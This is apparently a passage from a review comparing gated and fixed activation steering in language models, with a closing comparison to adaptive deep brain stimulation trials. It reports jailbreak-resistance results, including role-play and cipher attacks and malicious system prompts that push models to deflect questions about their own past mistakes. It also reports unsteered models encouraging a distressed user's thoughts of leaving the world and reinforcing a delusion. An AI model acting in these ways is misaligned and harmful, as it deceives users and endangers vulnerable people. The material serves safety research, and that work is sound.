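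The posterior gate, m_post, is recomputed at every token. It models a dimension's values under the wanted and unwanted behaviours as two bell curves, and edits the dimension only if its current value is more likely under the unwanted one. In the paper's own ablations, this gate contributed most of the improvement.

The calculation assumes that wanted and unwanted behaviour are equally common. Fereidouni and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that an operator who expects mostly harmless text could lower the prior probability of unwanted behaviour. At a base rate of one in a thousand, Bayes' rule would require a value to be 999 times as likely under unwanted behaviour as under wanted behaviour, and a value from one weakly informative dimension would almost never be. If a token-level gate is applied first, the relevant base rate is the rate among tokens that pass the gate, which should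 be higher.

AlphaSteer, the method of Sheng and colleagues, is selective without an explicit trigger. It multiplies the activation by a matrix M and adds the result:

h′ = h + αMh

Mh should be close to zero for benign prompts and close to the refusal vector r for malicious ones. To keep it near zero for benign prompts, the researchers collect activations from many such prompts and find the directions in which these vary least. They restrict M so that it acts only on those directions, which approximate the null space of the benign data. They then fit M by least squares so that it maps malicious activations close to r.

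AlphaSteer has no threshold, so a small change in the activation causes only a small change in the edit, whereas a hard gate can treat two nearly identical requests very differently. But the matrix still determines how strongly each prompt is steered, so the same kinds of error are possible as with a detector. An unfamiliar benign prompt may have a component in the directions that M responds to, and it would then receive part of a refusal vector. A malicious prompt whose activations stay within the benign directions would receive almost no steering.

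### A floor on the Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) introduced activation capping, a method between the fixed and triggered designs. Capping runs at every token but changes an activation only when one measured quantity falls below a floor.

That quantity is how closely the model keeps to its usual character, the helpful AI assistant. The researchers began with 275 other characters, from consultants to ghosts. They wrote five system prompts for each and asked the same 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per character. They then averaged the activations over the answers in which the model had taken on the role. In all three models they studied (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B), these averages varied most along a line from fantastical or theatrical characters to evaluators, analysts and similar professionals. The default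 assistant lay close to the professional end.

The Assistant Axis is the default assistant's average activation minus the characters' average. It closely resembles the main direction of variation among the characters, but Lu and colleagues recommend using the difference because the main direction might represent something else in another model.

#### What a model's position predicts

To test whether leaving the assistant's usual range leads to harm, the researchers created 2,750 opening exchanges in which a model played a character, and followed each with 440 harmful questions, asked separately. The model's position on the axis during the opening correlated with its rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52, depending on the model. Openings near the assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers, but openings far from it often didn't either. For example, an angel and a demon are about equally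 far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. The axis is therefore better for recognising safe states than dangerous ones, and an alarm based on it would often trigger falsely.

Models also drift along the axis without anyone trying to cause it. The researchers ran 100 simulated conversations on each of four subjects, with another language model playing the user for up to 15 turns. The models stayed within the assistant's range when helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI.

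The researchers then used numerical summaries of the meaning of 15,000 messages to test how well the user's latest message predicted the model's position in its reply. The message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in the change from the previous reply. The model's position seems to depend mostly on what the user has just said rather than on its previous position. Some of the gap between these percentages is expected because the change also depends on the previous position, which the new message doesn't reveal. Users' messages also depend on the earlier conversation.

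A gate that checks only the first prompt will miss a conversation that changes later, and a latched gate will keep correcting the model after the user has gone back to ordinary questions. In one example, a user persuaded Qwen to act as a broker of inside information. Requests for ordinary explanations then gradually brought the model back to its usual range with no intervention. In half of the runs, it went on to refuse to help obtain a fake passport.

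#### How the cap works

With v̂ as the axis scaled to length one and τ as the floor, the rule is

h′ = h − v̂ · min(h·v̂ − τ, 0)

If the projection h·v̂ is below the floor τ, the rule adds exactly enough of v̂ to raise it to τ. Otherwise, the minimum is zero and h does not change. The same direction is therefore used both to detect when a correction is needed and to make it.

To choose the floor, Lu and colleagues measured projections in 912,000 responses, some from the default assistant and some from a model playing a character. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the 25th gave the best balance between safety and capability. It is also roughly the average projection of the default assistant's responses. If ordinary responses are spread evenly around that average, nearly half of them fall below the floor. The cap would then act quite often, and its side effects would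 be small mainly because most of its pushes are small.

Capping one layer wasn't enough, so the researchers tried ranges of neighbouring layers. The best ranges were layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. With these settings, the cap reduced harmful responses to 1,100 jailbreak prompts by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Some settings slightly improved a few scores.

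These jailbreaks succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time on unsteered models, so a reduction of nearly 60% would still leave more than a quarter of them working. The researchers also chose the settings using the same tests that produced the main result, then checked them on individual conversations. Raj's retests of fixed steering on new data show why this matters. The main result compares capped models with unsteered ones, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from the floor and how much a constant push along the same axis would have achieved.

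The conversations show what the cap changes. In one, a simulated user in distress grew attached to Llama and began to talk about leaving the world behind, and the unsteered model encouraged the idea. The capped model had earlier suggested that the user also seek out other people, and it recognised the signs of serious distress. In another, a user's family was worried, and Qwen without the cap told the user that they were "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". With the cap, it gave more measured answers and did not reinforce the delusion.

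These replays reused the user's original messages, so they don't show how the conversation would have gone if the user had been responding to the capped model. Lu and colleagues also note that none of their models was a frontier or reasoning model, and that simulated users may not behave like real ones.

### The same tokens under four rules

The differences between these rules are easiest to see on a number line. Suppose the average projection is −2 for misaligned examples and +2 for aligned ones, and the aligned projections have a standard deviation of 0.5. The boundary is at 0 and the cap's floor is at 0.5. For fixed steering, α = 1 means a push of 4, the distance between the two averages.

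| Starting position | Fixed (α = 1) | Target projection (α = 0) | Mirroring (α = 1) | Cap (floor 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| −0.1 | 3.9 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 2 (aligned) | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Fixed steering moves the aligned token from 2 to 6, which is eight standard deviations above the aligned average. The other rules leave it at 2, which illustrates the case for triggered intervention.

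The selective rules differ in how they treat tokens near the boundary. Target projection moves a token at −0.1 to 2 but leaves one at +0.1 alone, so two nearly identical activations end up far apart. Mirroring avoids this jump because its correction shrinks to zero at the boundary, but it reverses the order of the tokens it corrects, so the most misaligned one ends up looking the most aligned. The cap also avoids the jump and makes the smallest corrections to the tokens at −3 and −1, but it only brings a token to the edge of the acceptable range.

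The example above uses low strengths. For honesty on Llama 3.3 70B, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* chose α = 4 for fixed steering, 36 for target projection and 4 for mirroring. With the same class averages, those values would move the token at −1 to 15, 20 and 7 respectively. At these strengths, target projection moves the tokens it selects further than fixed steering does, so a mistake by its gate does correspondingly more harm.

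### Where the two sides disagree

Supporters of either design can accept all of these formulas and still disagree about what to deploy. They disagree about whether the side effects a gate avoids outweigh the failures it misses, and whether it does better than a random gate that intervenes equally often. Stability is also in dispute, because a gate that takes a new reading at every token partly measures the effects of its own earlier edits. They also disagree about how many false triggers are tolerable when almost all traffic is harmless and each trigger sets off a strong edit. A boundary fitted to today's model and users may be wrong once either changes, and they disagree about whether operators can detect that drift and refit the gate in time.

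## Does gating keep the benefit and reduce the harm?

Seven papers compare gated and fixed steering on the same language models. In most comparisons, gated steering achieves much of what fixed steering does and damages the model's other abilities less. But gated steering also intervenes less often, which could reduce the damage even if the gate's timing were poor. Only one paper reports testing its gate against one that fired equally often at random, and its gate did no better than the random one.

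### Honesty and compassion under a malicious prompt

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* has the most direct comparison, testing fixed steering, target projection and mirroring on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B. The researchers used a malicious system prompt to make each model misbehave, then measured how far steering restored its normal behaviour. In the honesty tests, the prompt described a mistake the model had made in an earlier session, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and told it to deflect questions about the mistake. In the compassion tests, it told the model to be dismissive towards people in distress.

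Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for honesty or compassion, and separately for coherence. For each method, the researchers picked the layer and strength with the best honesty or compassion score among those that kept coherence at or above 90% of its normal level.

| Model and behaviour | Normal prompt | Malicious prompt | Fixed | Target projection | Mirroring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
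| Llama, honesty | 93 | 24 | 75 | 77 | 62 |
| Llama, compassion | 81 | 25 | 78 | 75 | 71 |
| Qwen, honesty | 94 | 31 | 80 | 66 | 54 |
| Qwen, compassion | 83 | 20 | 71 | 77 | 78 |

All three methods recovered a good part of the lost behaviour, and coherence stayed between 87 and 95. Fixed steering had its clearest advantage on honesty in Qwen, where it closed 78% of the gap between the malicious and normal prompts, compared with 56% for target projection and 37% for mirroring. The likely reason is that honest and dishonest answers overlap more in Qwen's activations, so methods that rely on a boundary between them leave more dishonest tokens uncorrected, while fixed steering doesn't need a boundary.

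The methods differed more in their effects on unrelated tasks. These are Llama's scores on MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, with the same settings:

| Vector in use | Unsteered | Fixed | Target projection | Mirroring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 82.2 | about 69 | 65.8 | 78.9 |
| Compassion | 82.2 | about 75 | 78.3 | 82.1 |

Mirroring did little damage with either vector. On Llama, target projection with the honesty vector did more damage than fixed steering, because its gate fired on neutral text and each correction was large. The same method lost only about 0.6 points on Qwen, so the problem was a badly placed boundary in Llama.

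The ranking was similar on two tests of Llama's open-ended answers. MT-Bench scores short conversations, and AlpacaEval compares each steered answer with the unsteered model's. Fixed steering scored below the unsteered model on both tests, while mirroring scored close to it.

The researchers later tested the methods on toxicity, which they had not used to develop them. On Llama, all three methods restored most of the normal score. But fixed steering won only 6% of AlpacaEval comparisons at its chosen strength, where 50% would mean no loss, and only 37% at a third of that strength. Mirroring won between 49% and 53% at every strength. The researchers measured toxicity at layer 26 and AlpacaEval at layer 29, so the two sets of scores don't come from exactly the same edit.

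Side effects also built up over long conversations, which a benchmark of single answers would not have shown. In the compassion tests, a second copy of Llama played a distressed user for ten turns. Under fixed steering, coherence declined, and the share of repeated four-word sequences within an answer rose from about 4% to 18% by turn nine. With mirroring, that share stayed stable. In five-turn conversations about honesty, answers remained coherent under all three methods, but those produced with fixed steering reused the most sentences from earlier turns.

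The researchers chose their settings in a way that was somewhat unfair to fixed steering. They looked for the strongest effect that left the text coherent, without considering MMLU. Raj's procedure, which limits capability loss before choosing a strength, would probably have picked a weaker fixed edit with less effect and less damage.

Much of the benefit also came from steering the prompt. When the researchers steered only the tokens Llama generated, honesty reached 38 with fixed steering and 42 with either gated method, compared with 62 to 77 when they steered the prompt as well. They suggest that steering the prompt weakens the malicious instruction before the answer begins. If so, reacting to each new token of the answer contributed fairly little in these tests.

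### Toxicity at an equal cost to capability

A comparison at one steering strength can favour either design, because stronger steering usually increases both the intended effect and the harm. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues therefore ran every method at a range of strengths and compared the lowest toxicity each could reach without raising perplexity by more than 5% or lowering MMLU by more than 3%.

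The DSAS paper adds its gate to contrastive activation addition, inference-time intervention (ITI) and LinEAS. ITI pushes activations across a classifier's boundary, and LinEAS learns a transformation that makes activations from toxic text resemble those from non-toxic text. The table gives the toxicity of the models' output, in percent, without and then with the gate.

| Edit | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
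|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 13.7 → 8.6 | 4.5 → 3.5 | 14.2 → 9.8 |
| ITI | 16.5 → 11.8 | 7.0 → 3.2 | 18.8 → 13.8 |
| LinEAS | 9.8 → 4.0 | 6.5 → 2.3 | 15.6 → 12.8 |

The gate lowered toxicity in all nine cases, by 18% to 65%. This is some of the best evidence for gating, because the edit and the limit on lost capability are the same with and without the gate.

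A gated method does not necessarily beat a fixed one. Under the same limits on Gemma, toxicity was 14.1% with CAST (the prompt-level gate of Lee and colleagues), 6.9% with AlphaSteer, and 4.5% with contrastive activation addition, which had no gate. The methods differ in their edits as well as their gates, and Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues configured the competing methods themselves, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere.

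Fereidouni and colleagues found a similar advantage on two other small models, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 1.7B. At equal toxicity, both CAST and DSAS disturbed each model's predictions of ordinary text less than constant steering did. The advantage was less consistent on MMLU, where all the methods performed about equally on Qwen across most of the range.

Under the same limit on lost capability, DSAS alone reduced Gemma's toxicity from 6.52% to 3.52% in tests, and DSAS with dimension-level gates (GAPS) reduced it to 0.48%.

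One of their comparisons is relevant to whether a gate helps simply because it edits fewer dimensions. They added two rules to CAST, each of which leaves some dimensions unedited. One was the posterior gate from GAPS. The other edits a dimension whenever its value is within the usual range for toxic text, even if that value is just as common in harmless text. On Gemma, the posterior gate lowered toxicity from 3.70% to 3.06%, while the other rule raised it to 4.52%. On Qwen, both rules helped. Editing fewer dimensions therefore didn't guarantee an improvement, although the comparison didn't control for how many dimensions each rule edited.

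### Refusing harmful requests

Fixed steering looks worst when the edit is a strong refusal vector. Sheng and colleagues tested one on three models against seven kinds of jailbreak. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of jailbreaks the model resisted, and the second is its average score on four tests of usefulness: safe questions that sound dangerous, general instructions and two sets of mathematics problems.

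| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 48.0 / 67.1 | 20.6 / 77.6 | 24.7 / 63.8 |
| Refusal vector, always on | 100 / 29.1 | 100 / 19.7 | 99.4 / 2.4 |
| Surgical, always on | 82.8 / 59.3 | 80.3 / 53.5 | 42.1 / 59.2 |
| CAST, gated | 80.6 / 30.2 | 67.3 / 30.1 | 73.0 / 25.3 |
| AlphaSteer, selective | 91.9 / 67.3 | 97.3 / 75.9 | 98.2 / 62.4 |

The plain refusal vector stopped almost every attack but made the models much less useful. Gemma answered 6% of the safe questions, down from 82%, and solved none of the mathematics problems. Qwen still answered 72% of the safe questions, but its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 96% to 1%.

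This edit is too strong to deploy, so it poorly represents fixed steering in general. Surgical, which is also always on, is a better comparison because it leaves out the part of the refusal vector associated with wrongly refusing harmless requests. AlphaSteer still beat Surgical on both usefulness and jailbreak resistance in all three models. CAST scored much lower than Surgical on usefulness in all three, mainly because of its failures on mathematics, and resisted more jailbreaks only on Gemma.

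AlphaSteer also had trouble with one of the seven attacks, which writes the harmful request in a cipher. On Llama, it stopped 63% of these attacks. The always-on vector stopped all of them, but only because it refused nearly everything else too. AlphaSteer may have missed some because an encoded request may not produce activations like those of the malicious prompts used to fit it.

*AdaSteer* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies two vectors at once, one pushing the model towards refusing and the other towards complying, and sets the strength of each from the prompt's activations. On the same three models, this raised resistance to jailbreaks from 30–41% to 86–92%. AlpacaEval scores stayed between 48% and 50%, so general quality declined little.

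The compliance vector accounts for much of this selectivity. When Zhao and colleagues removed it, Llama resisted jailbreaks just as well, but the share of safe questions it answered fell from 98% to 74%. Gemma's AlpacaEval score fell from 48% to 33%. Adjusting the refusal vector's strength to each prompt did not protect harmless requests well enough without the compliance vector to counteract it.

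The two refusal papers disagree badly about the methods they have in common. Sheng and colleagues report that CAST resisted 81%, 67% and 73% of jailbreaks on Llama, Qwen and Gemma. Zhao and colleagues report 63%, 42% and 34%. The papers share three authors, all three models and six of the seven kinds of attack. For AIM, a role-playing jailbreak, the results on Gemma are almost reversed:

| Resistance to AIM on Gemma 2 9B | CAST | Surgical |
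|---|---|---|
| Sheng and colleagues | 91% | 2% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 8% | 99% |

Even unsteered Qwen resisted 25% of the AIM prompts in one paper and 92% in the other, so the attack prompts or the test conditions must have differed. Each group also tested its own new method against older ones it had set up itself. A difference of a few points between a gated and a fixed method therefore means little, but the plain refusal vector did far too much damage for these problems to explain.

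### Giving up on solvable problems

Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, tried to stop models from inventing answers to mathematics problems that have no solution. They used a benchmark whose designers had made ordinary problems unsolvable by deleting a necessary fact or adding a contradiction. They trained one probe to predict whether a problem was solvable and another to predict whether the model would treat it as solvable, then used the probes' directions as steering vectors.

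On 280 solvable problems, unsteered Qwen3 4B gave up about 1% of the time. Constant steering raised this to roughly 60–80% at high strengths. Gated steering applied the edit only at tokens where the first probe put the chance that the problem was unsolvable above 50%. This kept the rate low on solvable problems, and the model still reported more often that unsolvable ones had no answer. Qwen3 30B showed the same pattern.

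The evidence about the benefit is weaker. The main results for unsolvable problems cover only the gated versions, so they don't show how many successes gating lost compared with ungated steering. On Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.1 8B, steering changed the probes' readings but had no measurable effect on how often the models gave up, with or without a gate. Unsolvable problems made up 81% of the first probe's training data, so a 50% threshold could trigger steering too readily if most users' problems are solvable.

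A simpler approach, mentioning in the prompt that a problem might be unsolvable, worked on every model that Xiros and colleagues tested. The models invented fewer answers and rarely gave up on solvable problems.

### A good probe that did no better than chance

The strongest evidence against gating comes from an attempt to shorten a model's reasoning. Reasoning models often stop to check their work, typically in a paragraph that begins with "Wait" or "But", and many of these checks change nothing. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) built a vector that makes a model continue the solution instead, and added it at every paragraph break after the first 256 tokens.

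On the full GSM8K test, this constant steering shortened the output of Qwen3 1.7B by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.82 percentage points. The drop in accuracy was larger on harder problems, reaching 8.2 points on the hardest level of MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems. This may be because the steering also removed checks that would have caught real mistakes.

A gate could preserve those checks by leaving steering on by default and switching it off when a useful check was about to begin. A safety gate does the reverse, leaving the edit off until it detects a risk, but both need a probe to find a rare state.

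To get training data, Vitenko interrupted the unsteered model before and after each of 43,539 checks and made it give its current answer. Only 1.8% of the checks turned a wrong answer into a right one. Another 41.4% left a right answer unchanged, and most of the rest began and ended with a wrong answer. Vitenko then trained a probe to predict, at each paragraph break, whether a useful check would start next. The probe's AUROC on new questions was 0.84.

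Vitenko set the threshold so that the gate fired at the 10% of breaks with the highest scores. Each time it fired, it turned steering off at that break and the next three. The control condition turned steering off for blocks of the same length that started at random breaks. Steering was off at about 28% of the breaks in both conditions, so they differed only in where the blocks began.

The test used 400 hard mathematics problems, with four answers to each. The last two columns show the number of checks per answer in a sample of 200 answers for each condition.

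| Steering | Accuracy | Tokens saved | Checks that fixed an error | Checks that left a right answer unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.74 | 21.1 |
| Constant | – | – | 0.12 | 1.3 |
| Random pauses | 87.75% | 29.5% | 0.24 | 2.9 |
| Pauses chosen by the probe | 86.75% | 20.1% | 0.48 | 7.6 |

The probe's gate kept no more accuracy than random pauses, scoring one point lower (95% confidence interval from 2.69 points lower to 0.62 points higher). It also saved fewer tokens, and the interval for that difference excluded zero.

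An AUROC of 0.84 sounds good, but useful checks followed only about 0.5% of the paragraph breaks. On new text without steering, the gate caught 36.6% of these, compared with the 10% that random firing would catch. Vitenko didn't measure the gate's precision, but a calculation from the published figures gives

precision ≈ (0.5% × 36.6%) / 10% ≈ 1.8%

About one trigger in 55 was therefore correct. Even a perfect probe would have reached only 5% precision at this firing rate, because there were 20 times as many triggers as useful checks.

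Wrong triggers also let many redundant checks through, because the gate often fired at the start of a long run of checks and pausing the steering let the whole run continue. Compared with the random pauses, the gate kept twice as many useful checks but 2.6 times as many redundant ones.

The label may also have been a problem. The probe's gate preserved 0.24 more error-fixing checks per answer than random pauses did. If each of those checks had been essential to a correct final answer, accuracy should have risen by far more than the upper end of the confidence interval. Vitenko acknowledges that a model might have found the right answer some other way. The probe could therefore predict the label fairly well and still be poor at identifying the checks the model needed.

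Vitenko also tried to make the edit itself selective by building the vector only from checks that had left a correct answer unchanged. The result was almost identical to a vector built from useful checks, and it reduced accuracy about as much as the original did.

### Why the random gate matters

Comparing a gate with a random gate that is on equally often can show whether it picked the right moments to steer. If the gate is compared only with constant steering, any difference could come from its being off more of the time.

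Vitenko's gate preserved about four times as many error-fixing checks as constant steering did. Pausing the steering at random, without a probe, preserved twice as many as constant steering and saved more tokens than the gate. Without this random control, the gate would have looked more promising, because its whole advantage over constant steering would have seemed to come from the probe finding those checks.

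None of the other six papers includes a rate-matched random gate in its main comparisons. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues discuss an uninformative probe, with which their method falls back to weaker constant steering, but this doesn't show how much good timing contributes when the probe works.

The lack of a random-gate control matters less for the refusal results. A random gate treats harmful and harmless prompts alike, so one that fired on half of all prompts would make the model refuse roughly half of each. It couldn't stop more than 90% of jailbreaks and leave ordinary answers almost untouched, as AlphaSteer did. The toxicity results are also fairly convincing, because the researchers tested constant steering at many strengths, and weaker constant steering did worse than gated steering for the same loss of capability. A lower average dose therefore can't be the whole explanation,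 though steering in bursts might still be less disruptive than steering continuously.

The honesty and compassion results don't show whether reading every token adds anything. Mirroring restored good behaviour under a malicious prompt and left MMLU nearly intact, so its gate evidently distinguished the two kinds of text, but reading the system prompt once might have done that too. To test this, the random gate would have to fire as often as the real one within each kind of text. It should also use the same strength and pause for equally long, as Vitenko's random gate did.

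Vitenko's experiment was about the length of reasoning, not safety, and used one small model and one kind of task. Vitenko says other forms of selective control might still work. Lee and colleagues' results with CAST suggest that harmful requests may be easier to detect than useful checks.

But useful checks were about as rare in Vitenko's data as risky prompts might be in deployment, whereas safety papers often test on sets where harmful prompts are common. Under the condition from the previous section, TPR² must exceed the duty cycle D. A safety gate that caught 36.6% of risky cases and fired 10% of the time would have a TPR²/D of about 1.3, only slightly better than a fixed edit, compared with 74 for the more accurate gate in the earlier example.

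## What trials of adaptive brain stimulation found

Neurologists have compared adaptive and continuous deep brain stimulation (DBS) in people with Parkinson's disease since 2013. Several small trials found that adaptive DBS controls symptoms better. The largest trial could not establish this, and it found little evidence that adaptive DBS causes fewer side effects.

### How the stimulator follows the brain signal

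Parkinson's disease makes movements slow and muscles stiff. In many patients, these symptoms vary during the day as each dose of levodopa, the main drug, takes effect and wears off. A constant level of stimulation can therefore be too weak at some hours and too strong at others, when it may cause dyskinesia (involuntary movements).

An adaptive stimulator needs a signal that follows these changes. The implanted electrodes pick up the combined electrical activity of nearby neurons, and most devices track the beta band, which is the activity between 13 and 30 cycles per second. As Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, beta activity is strong when medication has worn off and falls as slowness and stiffness ease. It is a poor guide to tremor. Differences in beta activity between patients explain only about 17–20% of the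 differences in symptom severity. But a stimulator relies on changes within one patient, which that figure doesn't measure.

The stimulator in the largest trial, made by Medtronic, offers two rules. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2025), from the US regulator that approved the adaptive feature, describes both:

- Single threshold: the current rises while beta power is above the threshold and falls while it is below.
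- Dual threshold: the current rises while beta power is above an upper threshold, falls while it is below a lower one, and stays the same in between.

In the trial, the single-threshold rule typically changed the current over a quarter of a second, fast enough to respond to individual bursts of beta activity. The dual-threshold rule took about two and a half minutes to raise the current and five minutes to lower it, so it followed the slower effects of medication.

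Under both rules, the current stays between limits that a clinician sets for each patient. These averaged about 2.1 and 3 milliamps, so stimulation never stopped. The energy delivered depends on the square of the current:

energy = current² × frequency × pulse width × impedance

A patient receives about half as much energy at 2.1 milliamps as at 3 milliamps. The equivalent for a language model would be a weak edit that is always on and a gate that strengthens it.

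### Early laboratory studies

Little and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Advanced Parkinson Disease*, tested eight patients in short sessions soon after surgery. Their system turned stimulation on when beta power rose above a threshold and off when it fell below. Raters who didn't know which kind of stimulation a patient was receiving scored motor symptoms 27% better with adaptive than with continuous stimulation, although the adaptive kind was on only 44% of the time. It also did better than stimulation that came on at random, which suggests that the timing mattered.

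Sessions this short leave out most of the conditions a stimulator has to work under at home, including sleep, exercise and the medication cycle. The operation can also suppress beta activity for several weeks. If the benefit of earlier stimulation takes time to fade, a brief period of reduced stimulation will look better than a whole day of it would.

Even so, Rosa, Arlotti and colleagues (2015), in *Adaptive deep brain stimulation in a freely moving parkinsonian patient*, wrote that adaptive DBS had recently "proved superior" to continuous DBS, but that nobody had yet tested it for long in people who could move freely. Koeglsperger and colleagues later cited three studies, including the 2013 one, that found better motor control with adaptive DBS, and three that found the two about equally effective.

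They also cite a meta-analysis by An, Yin and colleagues (2023), which pooled 19 studies with fewer than 15 patients each. In their summary, adaptive DBS improved motor symptoms by about 34% and reduced stimulation energy by about 55% relative to continuous DBS. If the 34% is a gain over continuous DBS, it is surprisingly high, because Little and colleagues found 27% and several studies found no difference. The energy figure is easier to explain, because a system that is off half the time saves about half the energy.

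### A small blinded trial at home

*Personalized chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation outperforms conventional stimulation in Parkinson's disease* (Oehrn, Cernera and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2024) reported a blinded trial of adaptive DBS outside the laboratory. Each of the four men in the trial received both adaptive and continuous DBS without knowing which was on.

The trial used a faster rhythm instead of beta activity, in the gamma band at about 60–90 cycles per second. Stimulation can synchronise this rhythm with its pulses, and the rhythm's strength tracked the patients' medication state more accurately than beta activity did. According to Koeglsperger and colleagues, adjusting stimulation to that state significantly reduced the time patients spent with their most bothersome motor symptoms and didn't make other symptoms worse.

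This is better evidence than an unblinded comparison because patients' expectations can't easily explain the difference. But the researchers chose the signal and settings separately for each of the four men, so the result is evidence of what a specialist team can achieve with selected patients, not of what would happen in an ordinary clinic.

### The ADAPT-PD trial

Bronte-Stewart, Beudel and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease*, reported the main results of ADAPT-PD, the largest trial. It enrolled 68 people who already had a stimulator and were stable on continuous DBS. Participants first spent about a month on their usual settings. Clinicians then took up to two months to set up the adaptive modes, and participants spent a month in each mode that they and their clinician found acceptable. Afterwards they could continue with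 their preferred mode for about ten months.

Patients who used both adaptive modes received them in random order and didn't know which was on. But all patients received continuous DBS first and knew when they were on it. Only 45 of the 68 reached the adaptive test period, where 40 used the dual-threshold mode and 35 used the single-threshold mode.

The main outcome was "good on time", the hours per day when symptoms are under control and there is no troublesome dyskinesia. Patients recorded it in a diary every half hour. A patient counted as a success if adaptive DBS reduced this time by no more than two hours a day. The trial's goal was success in at least half of patients, and 91% met this criterion in the dual-threshold mode and 79% in the single-threshold mode.

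The two-hour allowance is generous, because the FDA considers a change of one hour clinically significant. A patient could lose an hour and a half of good time every day and still count as a success. The original allowance was one standard deviation, but the FDA found that this made a false positive more likely. Because the two-hour allowance replaced it only after the trial, a formal statistical test was not possible.

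The average changes from continuous DBS are more informative:

| Hours a day (± standard error) | Single threshold | Dual threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Good on time | +0.6 ± 0.6 | +1.3 ± 0.5 |
| "Off" time, when symptoms return | −0.7 ± 0.6 | −1.6 ± 0.4 |
| Time with troublesome dyskinesia | −0.3 ± 0.2 | −0.1 ± 0.2 |

The gain with the dual-threshold mode is large enough to matter to patients, who had averaged 12.3 hours of good on time a day on continuous DBS. But the gain varied widely between patients. Koeglsperger and colleagues report that good on time rose in 22 patients and fell in 13 with the dual-threshold mode, and rose in 13 and fell in 16 with the single-threshold mode.

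This variation also helps explain why small studies have had more dramatic results. The standard error of 0.5 hours for 40 patients implies that individual changes had a standard deviation of about three hours. In a study of eight patients, the average gain would therefore have to be about 2.6 hours to be statistically significant, twice what ADAPT-PD found. If the true gain is about 1.3 hours, any study of that size that reports a significant gain on this measure will have overestimated it.

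#### Blinding and selection

Patients who know they are receiving a new treatment may expect to feel better, and the diary depends entirely on their own judgement. The fixed order is also a problem, because anything else that changed over those months would look like an effect of adaptive DBS. Clinicians' ratings also improved with the dual-threshold mode, by 2.6 points on a 132-point scale, but the clinicians weren't blinded either. Quality-of-life scores did not change.

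The choice of patients favoured continuous DBS. All of them already responded to it, so they had less room to improve, and the trial left out people for whom it works badly. The patients' continuous settings were also well established, whereas their adaptive settings were new.

The set-up period favoured adaptive DBS, because patients who found a mode unacceptable did not enter the test period in that mode. When the FDA included them, the success rate fell from 91% to 79% for the dual-threshold mode and from 79% to 64% for the single-threshold mode. The lower confidence limit for the single-threshold mode was then 46%, below the trial's 50% goal. These figures still exclude patients whose brain signal was too weak or noisy to use.

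#### Energy, side effects and preference

Adaptive DBS delivered 13–15% less energy than continuous DBS, a much smaller reduction than the 55% in the meta-analysis. The FDA did not consider the 13–15% reduction clinically significant. Sensing also uses power, and the single-threshold mode samples the signal four times as often as the dual-threshold mode. Battery life improved by a median of 5% a year with the dual-threshold mode and fell by 4% with the single-threshold mode.

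The trial found no clear reduction in side effects. Time with troublesome dyskinesia barely changed, nor did scores for voice problems, which stimulation can cause, change much. Adverse events related to stimulation affected 4.7% of patients before the adaptive settings were introduced, 56% during set-up and 28% during the test period. These figures come from the FDA's full group of 85, which includes 17 people who received stimulation aimed in a particular direction.

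The increase doesn't prove that adaptive DBS is more harmful, because changing any stimulator's settings can bring symptoms back for a while, and the trial counted problems that needed reprogramming as adverse events. A fair comparison would have needed a second group on continuous stimulation whose settings clinicians adjusted over the same months.

Most patients preferred the adaptive modes to their earlier continuous DBS. In a survey at the end of the test period, 70% preferred the dual-threshold mode and 10% preferred continuous DBS. For the single-threshold mode, the figures were 67% and 21%. Medtronic's *BrainSense™ and Adaptive DBS (aDBS)*, a summary for clinicians, gives the share who preferred adaptive DBS as 98%. This figure appears to be based on the 44 of 45 patients who stayed on adaptive DBS for the long-term follow-up, but anyone who chose continuous DBS at that point had to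 leave the study.

Koeglsperger and colleagues note that about 45% of patients preferred adaptive DBS even though they had fewer good hours with it. The researchers suggest it may have had benefits not recorded in the diary, such as steadier symptoms. Enthusiasm for a new treatment could also explain the preference, and an unblinded trial can't separate the two explanations.

The FDA concluded that adaptive DBS is a reasonable option for carefully selected patients, but that the trial's limitations prevent a firm conclusion that it is more effective than continuous DBS. Medtronic also acknowledges that it "cannot conclude superiority".

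### Eight patients in ordinary care

In *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, Busch, Kaplan and colleagues (2025) followed eight patients who used the dual-threshold mode of the commercial device. Patients answered short questionnaires at home for about two weeks during each kind of stimulation, and they knew which kind they were receiving.

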